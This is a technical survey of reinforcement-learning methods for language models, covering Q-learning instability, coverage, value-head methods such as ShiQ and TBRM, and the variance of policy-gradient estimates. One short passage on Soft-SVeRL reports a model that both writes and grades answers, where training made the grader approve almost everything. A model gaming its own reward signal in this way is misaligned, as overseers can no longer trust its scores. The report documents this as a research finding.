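Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the pretrained model, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from it. A token with a tiny probability under π<sub>ref</sub> now needs a very large Q-value to affect the result. In the example with errors of 0.05, β = 0.1 limits the bias to 0.05²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.0125, instead of 0.22. Smaller values of β allow more bias, and as β approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary maximum over all tokens that the pretrained model could write.

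### How the values can diverge

The estimates can also grow without limit. Take a network with a single weight w that gives a prefix the value w and its continuation the value 2w. Both true values are 0, so w should be 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on the step from the prefix to the continuation changes w to

$$w + 0.1\,(2w - w) = 1.1\,w$$

Fifty such updates multiply the weight by 117. If the data also include the next step, where the answer ends with a reward of 0, the update for that step changes w to w + 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 2w) = 0.6w. Together the two updates multiply w by 0.66, so repeating them shrinks w toward zero, its correct value.

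The explosion requires bootstrapping, function approximation, and off-policy data that leave out what follows. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and Abraham and colleagues note that it is the usual explanation for the instability of Q-learning with networks. Text can meet the third condition even though recorded answers are complete, because the maximum often falls on a token that no recorded answer contains at that point. The data then hold nothing that could correct that token's value.

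### What a good representation can guarantee

A pretrained model turns every prefix into a list of numbers, called features, that hold a lot of information about the text. Suppose there are d = 4,096 features, and some weighted sum of them gives the optimal Q-values almost exactly. A few thousand answers might then seem enough to find the weights.

Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang (2020) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can take exponentially many episodes even when a good linear approximation exists. Their hard problem adds features to the binary tree with one rewarded leaf. Each branch gets its own direction in d-dimensional space, and when d is large, exponentially many directions can be almost perpendicular to one another. If the weights at each level are the direction of the correct branch, the weighted sum of the features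 is 1 for that branch and within a small error δ of 0 for every other branch. A good linear approximation therefore exists, but the features don't reveal which leaf has the reward. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with dδ² until it reaches about 2<sup>T</sup>. Knowing the transitions and restarting from any prefix doesn't help, because the transitions in this tree are already as predictable as they are in text.

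Without that small error, the result for text is completely different. If the Q-values are exactly linear and the rewards involve no chance, a learner can proceed as follows:

1. At the current prefix, check the features of every possible next token.
2. If a token's features are a weighted sum of features whose Q-values are already known, compute its Q-value from those.
3. Otherwise, append the token and repeat the procedure from the longer prefix until the Q-value is known.

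Every episode adds at least one set of features that cannot be made by combining earlier sets, and d dimensions allow at most d of these. About 4,096 answers would be enough, however long they are. Wen and Van Roy proved a result of this kind for deterministic systems in 2013.

Randomness makes the problem hard even when the optimal action values are exactly linear in the features. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that some problems require a number of queries exponential in d or T, whichever is smaller, even if the learner can query a simulator at any state. The construction also needs an exponentially large set of actions.

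Text with a fixed answer checker avoids this second bound, but probably not the first. Nobody has shown that the optimal Q-values are exactly linear in a pretrained model's features, and the procedure above requires exact linearity. The hard tree is also artificial, since its features, unlike a real model's, carry no information about correctness. The theorems don't cover how much that information helps.

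### Separate value heads

ILQL, a method from Snell and colleagues, was an early attempt to make token-level Q-learning practical. It learns from a fixed dataset of text with rewards and uses three copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The first copy imitates the data. The second has small added networks, called heads, that predict Q and V for each token, and the third is the target network.

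ILQL avoids the maximum by training V towards the upper end of the Q-values of tokens that occur in the data, using a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It trains two Q-heads and uses the lower of their estimates, and it adds a penalty that pushes down the values of tokens outside the data. To generate text, it adds a multiple of Q − V to the logits of a model trained to imitate the data.

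In the main test, the model had to ask questions about a hidden image, losing 1 point for each turn in which the image couldn't be identified from the dialogue and 2 points whenever the reply was "yes" or "no". Plain imitation of the data scored −10.85, and imitation of only the best dialogues scored −7.48. A simpler method that estimates the values of the data's own policy, without repeated improvement through bootstrapping, scored −5.91, and ILQL scored −5.57. Most of the gain over imitation thus came from estimating values, with or without the repeated improvement. Under a stricter penalty that also covered replies such as "I can't tell", ILQL's lead over the simpler method grew from 0.34 to 1.06 points. On the original reward, for which the data were already nearly optimal, ILQL had no advantage. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the texts were short questions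 and comments, much shorter than a 1,000-token proof.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024) adapted these ideas in *VerifierQ* to score the steps of mathematical solutions. The scores help choose among sampled answers, so the method improves the selection without changing the model that writes them.

*Q-SFT* (2024) points out that new value heads are at a disadvantage because they start from random weights, even though the underlying model has learned a lot about which tokens are plausible.

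### Reading the logits as Q-values

The softer maximum suggests a way to do without new heads. If training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from π<sub>ref</sub>, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

A language model also gets its probabilities by exponentiating its logits and dividing each result by the total. Its logits can therefore be treated as Q-values that have been divided by β and had log π<sub>ref</sub> added. Clavier and colleagues built ShiQ on this idea and had to solve two problems.

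The first is the starting point for the Q-values. Adding 5 to every logit at a prefix leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. For Q-values the level matters, because it represents how good the prefix is. If the Q-values start as the pretrained logits, the Bellman error is above zero even when every reward is 0, so training would change a model that is already optimal. ShiQ therefore learns only the difference from the pretrained model's logits.

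The second problem is the slow journey of the reward. ShiQ adds up the Bellman equations from each position to the end of the answer, so that the values of the prefixes in between cancel. The loss at position t is

$$\left[R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta\big(v(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right]^2$$

where v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at prefix s. The final reward now appears directly at every position. The loss also accepts answers from any source, with no need for an importance ratio.

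On chat data with a 7-billion-parameter model, ShiQ earned about the same reward as CoPG. ShiQ learns from single answers, while CoPG needs pairs of answers to compare. ShiQ did better than CoPG on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark with rewards along the way. All these experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show how ShiQ would compare with PPO or GRPO on fresh samples.

### One equation for the whole answer

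Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, made that comparison with a simpler loss, known as TBRM. It uses only the sum over the whole answer:

$$\left[v(s_0) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\right]^2$$

The only value left is that of the prompt. When training begins, the log-ratio is 0, and the update raises the probability of answers whose reward exceeds βv(s<sub>0</sub>) and lowers the probability of the others. This is very close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. With one sample per prompt, TBRM used a third less memory than PPO and scored about one point higher on average at 7 billion parameters.

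Yuan and colleagues also prove that the number of answers TBRM needs grows only polynomially with T, times a factor that measures how much the data differ from the policies under consideration. The factor compares how often each policy reaches each state. This can be much smaller than a factor that compares whole episodes, but not for text, where only one path leads to each prefix, so the probability of reaching the final prefix is the probability of the whole answer. If the average ratio between the two policies is 1.01 per token, the factor after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

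ROVER, by He and colleagues, builds on their theorem about the values of a purely random policy. It replaces the maximum over next tokens with a plain average, so independent errors cancel. In real text, however, the exact values are too small to estimate.

The practical algorithm therefore differs greatly from the theorem. It samples answers from the current model and defines the Q-value of a token as a constant times log(π/π<sub>old</sub>), where π<sub>old</sub> is the model that produced the samples. The target for each token is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, plus the average Q-value over all possible next tokens. At the first update after sampling, π equals π<sub>old</sub> and all these Q-values are zero, so the update is just REINFORCE with a baseline. The average over next tokens matters only in later updates on the same samples. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter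 model lost the variety in its answers, and its chance of solving a problem within many attempts fell sharply.

### Does any of this match policy gradients at scale?

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Their starting update rule needs the advantage of every token, but these advantages add up to the reward minus the pass rate, so they only have to estimate the pass rate, which they do from 16 answers per prompt. After several approximations, they arrive at GRPO's loss with a different weight in place of the importance ratio.

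| Method | Model | Mean accuracy on maths and science tests | Best policy-gradient rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBRM, four samples per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.4% | 44.1% (GRPO) |
| ROVER | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.4% | 41.1% (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) |
| Bellman Policy Optimization | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 50.5% | 47.4% (CISPO) |

Each row uses a different set of tests, so the rows aren't comparable. ROVER's lead also depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, ROVER scored 36.5% and GRPO scored 35.3%. Still, losses derived from Bellman equations can match policy gradients on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

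Calling this a success for Q-learning would be an overstatement, because TBRM and Bellman Policy Optimization don't bootstrap from one token to the next, and none of the three methods takes a maximum over the vocabulary. In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that the two families are closely related. They use a squared error to train the log-ratio between the model and π<sub>ref</sub> to match the advantage divided by β. When the samples come from the current model, the gradient of that error is exactly the policy gradient, including the penalty for leaving π<sub>ref</sub>.

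Fewer researchers defend minimising the Bellman error token by token. Li (2026) writes in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* that this fails when the only reward comes at the end, and uses TBRM's sum instead. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, a version of TBRM with a group baseline solved 84% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 74% for a policy-gradient method. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, rising from 55% to 56%.

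Q-learning's main attraction was that it can learn from old data. But *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on competition maths and code, with far fewer samples, without using an off-policy value function, which it leaves to future work. When recent training methods use token-level values, as in the work of Manvi and colleagues, the values usually support a policy-gradient method and don't choose the tokens.

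## What does starting from a pretrained model change?

Policy-gradient methods avoid most of the trouble with value tables and Q-networks because they need averages over sampled answers, not a correct value for every prefix. The simplest such average is the pass rate p. Its standard error over n answers is √(p(1−p)/n), which doesn't depend on the vocabulary size or the horizon. For example, the standard error is 0.05 when p = 0.5 and n = 100.

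When success is rare, the standard error is large relative to the success rate p. If p is 1 in 100,000, the standard error for 100 answers is about 0.0003, or thirty times p. In 999 batches out of 1,000, none of the 100 answers is correct, so every reward is 0 and the rewards give no basis for preferring one answer to another. Learning therefore requires the model to sample some successes, and whether it does depends on where it starts.

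### How small slips compound

A policy that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 128,000 writes any particular 1,000-token text with probability 10<sup>-5107</sup>. A pretrained model does vastly better, but its chance of error still accumulates over 1,000 tokens. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each token. Its pass rate is then 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, which is one success in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the pass rate to 0.37, making success about 8,500 times more likely.

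Real text is usually easier than this, because a model can correct its mistakes and most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text. If only 100 of the 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, a 1% slip rate at those tokens again gives a 0.37 probability of no slips. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same observation to measure effective length, which is roughly the number of tokens that the prefix leaves uncertain.

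In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. They used some models as released and first fine-tuned others on examples containing the quotation. The table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 10,000 samples.

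| Model | As released: before | As released: after | Fine-tuned first: before | Fine-tuned first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model learned nothing in its released form because it never wrote the quotation and so never received a reward. After fine-tuning, it learned the task perfectly.

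But the starting probability doesn't by itself determine how much a model improves. On one competition maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B on the quotation, but a reward for the final answer raised it only to 10.2%. Each figure comes from 128 samples, so the standard errors are about 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points, and even this small rise is uncertain. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, the same model reached 92%. Clay and colleagues could write the partial-credit reward because they already had the solution to this one problem.

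Setlur and colleagues compare training on rewards with imitating an expert's correct solutions, in a setting where a solution earns more the sooner it appears. Training on rewards does better if the starting model's rewards on the same problem vary enough, and if the model has a fair chance of sampling an answer slightly better than its own average. Its advantage grows with the square root of the token limit, provided that the amount of data grows in proportion to that limit. This is because a model trained by imitation has to reproduce solutions of many lengths and styles, while rewards show directly which solutions were quick.

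### The coverage coefficient

Theorists usually measure the starting point relative to a target. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model π<sub>ref</sub>, the best policy π* multiplies the probability of each complete answer by exp(R/β) and rescales. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

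For a single prompt with rewards of 0 or 1, the factor is the same for every correct answer:

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.05 and a pass rate p of 0.3, this is 3.3. With the pass rate of 0.00004 from the slip example, it is about 23,000. Both values are close to 1/p, the average number of samples until the first success.

The factor can't exceed e<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> here, so for a pass rate p of 10<sup>-12</sup> it stays far below 1/p. This is only because the target is less ambitious. Even the best policy under that penalty would be right just 0.05% of the time.

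The coefficient is a maximum over prompts, so one prompt that the model almost never answers correctly is enough to make it very large. Training on the other prompts may still go well.

### Few rewards, many samples

Checking an answer can cost far more than generating it, for instance when the checker is a human expert or a slow proof program. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count the two costs separately. They study policies of the form

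$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle}{\beta}\right)$$

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the complete answer, θ is a list of d weights to learn, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the features weighted by θ. This resembles training only the last layer of a network with the rest frozen. The theory assumes that the best policy has this form, which is true if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It also assumes that the features and weights are bounded, and that the learner has access to an answer's features only after sampling that answer.

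A few rewards can be enough in this setting because only d numbers are unknown. With three features and no noise, the differences in reward between four well-chosen answers determine everything that matters about θ, so the learner can rank all other answers without checking them. With noise, an earlier algorithm called XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the best policy, however bad the coverage is. Nobody knows how to run XPO in a reasonable time, because choosing the next policy to explore with is a hard optimisation problem.

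Common methods such as online DPO sample answers from the current model and learn only about those answers. As a result, they can need about as many rewards as the coverage coefficient, even when d is small.

The number of samples is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound with a single prompt and one hidden good answer to which the pretrained model gives little probability. The learner may sample from the model with any weights θ it likes, but the hidden answer only becomes likely once θ already points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can try out directions, of which there are exponentially many in d, or draw roughly C<sub>cov</sub> answers from the pretrained model until the hidden one turns up. Unless it checks at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

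$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\text{cov}} \right\}$$

This is consistent with the procedure for exactly linear Q-values, which needed only about d answers. That procedure relied on inspecting the features of every possible next token, which is impossible for 10<sup>5107</sup> complete answers.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the number of rewards low and needs a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient. It works in two phases:

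1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of answers from the pretrained model and compare their features. Request rewards only for a pair whose difference in features is new, meaning that the pairs collected so far say little about it.
2. Fit θ to the differences in reward. Draw a new answer from the pretrained model, reweighted towards high predicted reward, and ignore the prediction wherever the collected pairs don't support it. Check the reward of this answer and of an ordinary one, add both to the data, and repeat.

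The collection in step 1 stays small no matter how many answers the algorithm draws, because only a limited number of answers can add a new direction in d dimensions. The reweighting in step 2 uses rejection sampling. The algorithm draws about C<sub>cov</sub> ordinary answers and accepts one with a probability that depends on its predicted reward.

The number of rewards needed is of order d²/(β · min(ε, β)) for rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring logarithms, and doesn't depend on coverage. For d = 4,096, d² alone is about 17 million, so the theorem describes how the requirements grow rather than how much data a practical training run needs. After training, the policy still needs about C<sub>cov</sub> draws from the pretrained model for each answer. Some extra sampling of this kind seems unavoidable, at least in this setting. Under a standard assumption from complexity theory, Foster and colleagues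 prove that no method that explores only with policies of the simple form above can be efficient in both rewards and computing time.

### Exploring one token at a time

The coefficient for whole answers can be huge even when the model is never far wrong at any single token. In the two-token language from earlier, a model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 produces the correct answer ABB with probability 1/8. The best policy doubles the probability of the right token at every step, from 1/2 to 1, so the factor for the whole answer is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. With the same factor of 2 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>.

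Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples a second algorithm needs depends on the token-level factor instead. It learns the weights for the last position first and works backwards, keeping a small set of informative prefixes from which it can restart generation. They present it as a proof of concept, and the number of samples it needs scales much worse with the other quantities.

The theorem requires a stronger assumption, that the best policy has the linear form at every token. Linear rewards don't imply this, and if it fails, the theorem gives no guarantee. The assumption makes the Q-values exactly linear in the features, apart from a shift that is the same for all tokens at a given prefix. This is the same condition that made Q-learning efficient in deterministic systems.

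*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct text of N tokens, from a vocabulary of k. When the reward comes only at the end, a variant of the policy gradient needs a number of checks proportional to 1/α, where α is the pretrained model's probability of the correct text. The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For a uniform model, 1/α is k<sup>N</sup>.

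If a checker instead confirms after every token that the text is still correct, the worst case falls to on the order of the text length times the vocabulary size V. With 1,000 tokens and V = 128,000, that is about 10<sup>8</sup> checks instead of 10<sup>5107</sup>. In experiments, prompts with an initial probability of success near zero stayed there when the reward came only at the end, but improved when it came at each step. However, the checker has to recognise every correct beginning, which for an open maths problem is nearly as hard as solving it.

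### Why next-token training tends to produce coverage

Nothing in pretraining refers to rewards, so it isn't obvious why it should leave a model with useful coverage. Chen and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here π<sub>D</sub> is the distribution that produced the training texts and π̂ is the trained model. Cov<sub>N</sub> is the share of texts from π<sub>D</sub> to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under π<sub>D</sub>, so lower is better. If the training texts contain correct answers to a task reasonably often, a low Cov<sub>N</sub> means that about N samples from the model will usually include a correct answer.

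Next-token training selects the model that gives the training texts the highest total log-probability. Suppose there are 10,000 texts, and a candidate model gives 500 of them 1,000 times less probability than the true distribution does. Its total log-probability on those 500 texts is lower by 500 × ln 1,000, or about 3,450. It can't make up much of this on the other texts because its probabilities must add up to one, though a more flexible model can gain more by overfitting. If the true distribution is among the models that training can select, training won't select a candidate with such a large deficit. The trained model can therefore severely underestimate the probability of only a small share of the texts.

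For models with frozen features and few weights, the resulting bound on Cov<sub>N</sub> is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of training texts, and it barely depends on the length of the texts. However, the bound applies to the model that exactly maximizes the likelihood of the training texts. Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each text, can produce a model whose coverage worsens in proportion to text length. In their theory, limiting the size of each update removes this problem.

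The argument also assumes that pretraining and later training use the same kinds of prompts. It counts each text separately, which is stricter than necessary for maths, where any working that leads to the right number will do. Nobody has yet worked out the minimum coverage required for reinforcement learning itself, as opposed to picking the best of N samples.

### When a lower loss means worse coverage

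Developers usually judge pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log π̂ over texts from π<sub>D</sub>. Up to a constant, this is the mean of log(π<sub>D</sub>/π̂), while the coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity. A few extreme cases can make the mean large. If an event occurs in one text in 1,000 but is missing from the training data, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The expected loss is then infinite, although the model does fine on 999 texts in 1,000.

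The loss of a whole text also tends to grow with its length. An excess loss of only 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. The general formula that converts loss into coverage then gives an upper bound of about 10<sup>43</sup> samples to succeed on 90% of prompts, which is too large to be useful.

Chen and colleagues showed both effects in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 5% of the graphs followed a rule too difficult to learn from the data, and the researchers varied the path length. The excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to the path length, while coverage stayed the same.

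In the other experiment, 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% required the opposite rule. The model couldn't determine which rule applied. The loss fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model increasingly favoured the common rule.

A simplified calculation shows that the checkpoint with the lowest loss may be the wrong one from which to start reinforcement learning. A model that follows each rule half the time has a loss of 0.69 per graph and solves 99.6% of the graphs within eight attempts. A model that follows the common rule 90% of the time has a much lower loss of 0.33 but solves only 95.7%. Chen and colleagues got better results by comparing checkpoints directly and choosing one that rarely gave a validation text much less probability than the other checkpoints did. Whether reinforcement learning then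 raises Pass@N, the share of problems solved within N attempts, is a separate question.

### One update changes every prefix

Coverage explains how a model finds correct answers to the training prompts, but not why practice on one problem helps with another, since two answers almost never share a long prefix. Practice carries over because the model uses the same weights for all prefixes, so changing even a few weights can affect its output after any of them.

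The last layer shows how this works. It multiplies the features φ(s) of a prefix by a matrix to get the logits. Suppose an answer with reward R contained token a at prefix s′. A policy-gradient step with learning rate η on this layer changes the logits at any other prefix s by

$$\eta\, R\, \langle \phi(s), \phi(s') \rangle \,\big(e_a - \pi(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

where e<sub>a</sub> is a list with 1 for token a and 0 for all others. A table is the special case in which the features of different prefixes have nothing in common, so the product in angle brackets is zero unless s = s′. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the formula for the whole network, which adds a second term for changes to the layers below.

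In real models the overlap is large. Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between the features of different samples in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If a step raises the logit of a plus sign by 0.03 at one prefix, it raises it by about 0.02 at a typical other prefix, through the last layer alone. This helps where a plus sign is also correct and hurts elsewhere. Tomihari proves that when all such overlaps are positive, a rewarded token also gets the largest boost at every other prefix. This would make the model generally more confident, and may partly explain why its answers become less varied during training. Only the second term lets an update treat different contexts differently.

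*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that these overlaps change during fine-tuning, but mostly in size, while their pattern stays stable. This gives some support to the theory's frozen-feature assumption, though the evidence comes from adapting models to new subject areas, not from reinforcement learning.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how much of a model's learning on one prompt comes from training on other prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small training step based on a prompt's own answers changed the model's output for that prompt less than twice as much as a step based on a different prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own answers accounted for under 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt.

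Training that starts from a pretrained model can still work when many rewards are wrong. Wilson and colleagues replaced the correct solutions with the most common of 16 sampled answers. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those prompts, because the effect of the other prompts outweighed that of the wrong label.

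Errors cancel in this way only if they are unrelated. Over B prompts, the sum of unrelated errors grows in proportion to √B, while the part of the gradient that the prompts share grows in proportion to B. Reversing each reward independently with probability 0.3 shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues instead reversed the same share of rewards by a rule based on answer length, they destroyed the direction. Even with unrelated errors, training on the true solutions still gave a better result by the end of the run.

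### When updates interfere

The same sharing can damage abilities that the training was not intended to change. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards, which carry no information about quality. With 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on the school maths test GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps. Its scores fell much less on MMLU, which tests general knowledge (from about 65% to 62%), and on IFEval, which tests instruction following (from about 79% to 77%). With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed.

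Overlap between prefixes is therefore uneven. Maths updates mostly affected maths, although training on the 100 prompts was enough to ruin performance on test problems outside that set. Whether training helps or hurts also depends on the starting model. Random rewards on a narrow set of maths prompts improved the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probably because they reinforced mostly correct methods that the model already used.

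Interference can be worse when one model does two tasks. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the same weights write the answers and grade them against a checklist, so an update can raise the reward as much by making the grader more lenient as by improving the answers. Without a countermeasure, the grader came to approve almost everything, and the model's IFEval score dropped by about 19 points over 400 steps, to well below its starting value.

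## How noisy is the policy gradient when the reward comes only at the end?

Once a model samples some correct answers, training has rewards to learn from, but each update still relies on an estimate of the policy gradient. The estimate averages over a limited number of answers, each with a single reward for a thousand or more tokens. Most of those tokens may have had little effect on the result, but the reward multiplies the gradient of every one.

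### Why the number of possible answers drops out

For one prompt x, the expected reward J is a sum over all possible answers, and only their probabilities depend on the weights θ. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[R\,g]$$

The second step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The sum then weights each answer by its probability, so it is an average that we can estimate by sampling answers from the model. Ronald Williams published the resulting method, REINFORCE, in 1992.

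One sampled answer gives the estimate R·g. Let σ² be its variance, meaning its expected squared distance from the true gradient. Averaging the estimates from n independent answers reduces the variance to σ²/n. This formula doesn't include the number of possible answers, 10<sup>5107</sup>. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy depends on how large σ² is compared with the squared length of the true gradient.

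A baseline b can reduce σ² without changing the average. Subtracting it from the reward changes the expectation by −b·E[g], and

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The proof works for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

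### A thousand coin flips

Suppose an answer has T tokens, each either 0 or 1. Each token has its own logit, set so that both values have probability 1/2. The reward is 1 if the first token is 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the other tokens are.

The entry of g for a token is +1/2 if the token is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. With the mean reward of 1/2 as the baseline, R − b is also +1/2 or −1/2. Multiplying the two gives:

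- For the first token, the signs always match, so the product is always 1/4.
- For each of the other tokens, the product is +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/16.

The true gradient is therefore 1/4 in its first entry and 0 elsewhere, so its squared length is 1/16. The gradient estimate from one episode has a total variance of (T − 1)/16. Averaging n episodes divides this variance by n, so it equals the squared length of the true gradient when n = T − 1, which is 999 episodes for a 1,000-token answer.

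Without the baseline, the first entry is 1/2 or 0 and has a variance of 1/16, while each of the others has a variance of 1/8. The total variance is (2T − 1)/16, about twice the total with the baseline, so 1,999 episodes are needed.

The noise scale, ν, is the ratio of noise variance to squared signal for one episode. It determines how closely an averaged gradient points in the right direction. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the expected cosine between an unbiased estimate from n episodes and the true gradient as 1/√(1 + ν/n). A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the coin-flip example with T = 1,000, the formula gives 0.13 for 16 episodes, 0.71 for 999 and 0.95 for 9,000.

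The number of episodes needed grows linearly with answer length. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles it, while the number of possible answers rises from 10<sup>301</sup> to 10<sup>602</sup>. The number of episodes grows exponentially if success becomes rare as answers get longer. For example, if the reward required all T tokens to be 1, the noise scale without a baseline would be 2<sup>T</sup> − 1, because only one episode in 2<sup>T</sup> would earn a reward.

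### What the coin flips leave out

Growth is still at most linear when tokens depend on one another, as real tokens do. The vector g is a sum of T token gradients. Each token's gradient averages to zero given the prefix, so the dot products between different tokens' gradients also average to zero, and the expected squared length of g is the sum of the token gradients' expected squared lengths. Multiplying g by a reward between 0 and 1 can't make it longer. Wei and colleagues use this to show that the noise variance is at most C × T, where C bounds the expected squared length of one token's gradient. The noise scale then also grows at most linearly, provided that the true gradient doesn't shrink as answers get longer.

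The independence assumption makes the noise in the example harmless. The noise moves 999 logits that don't affect the reward, and the first logit still moves the right way after every episode. In a language model, all tokens share the same weights, so random updates from the other 999 tokens also change the probability of the one that mattered. Sharing weights can also help, when several useful tokens move them in the same direction.

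Most real tokens are also far more predictable than coin flips. If 900 of the 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.99 and the other 100, including the decisive first one, were coin flips, the noise scale would be about 135 instead of 999. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that high variance is less of a practical problem for language models than in games or robotics, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. More recent work on long reasoning gives less support for this view.

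### Baselines from the other answers

The mean reward on a prompt is its pass rate, which is unknown, so most current methods estimate it from a group of G answers to that prompt.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gives each answer the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers in its group as its baseline. This baseline doesn't depend on the answer, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, so its baseline does depend on the answer's own reward. Han and Hu show that the result is still exactly the RLOO gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G. For G = 16 the factor is 0.94, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

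GRPO also subtracts the group mean, but then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of the answer. The table shows the advantages before they are divided by length.

| Method | 5 of 16 correct: right answer | 5 of 16 correct: wrong answer | 1 of 16 correct: right answer | 1 of 16 correct: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.73 | −0.33 | +1.00 | −0.07 |
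| Dr. GRPO | +0.69 | −0.31 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| GRPO | +1.48 | −0.67 | +3.87 | −0.26 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from GRPO because both bias the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Dividing by answer length gives each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 500-token answer. Training can then favour long wrong answers, which may explain part of the growth in answer length that other researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Without the two divisions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and accuracy did not drop.

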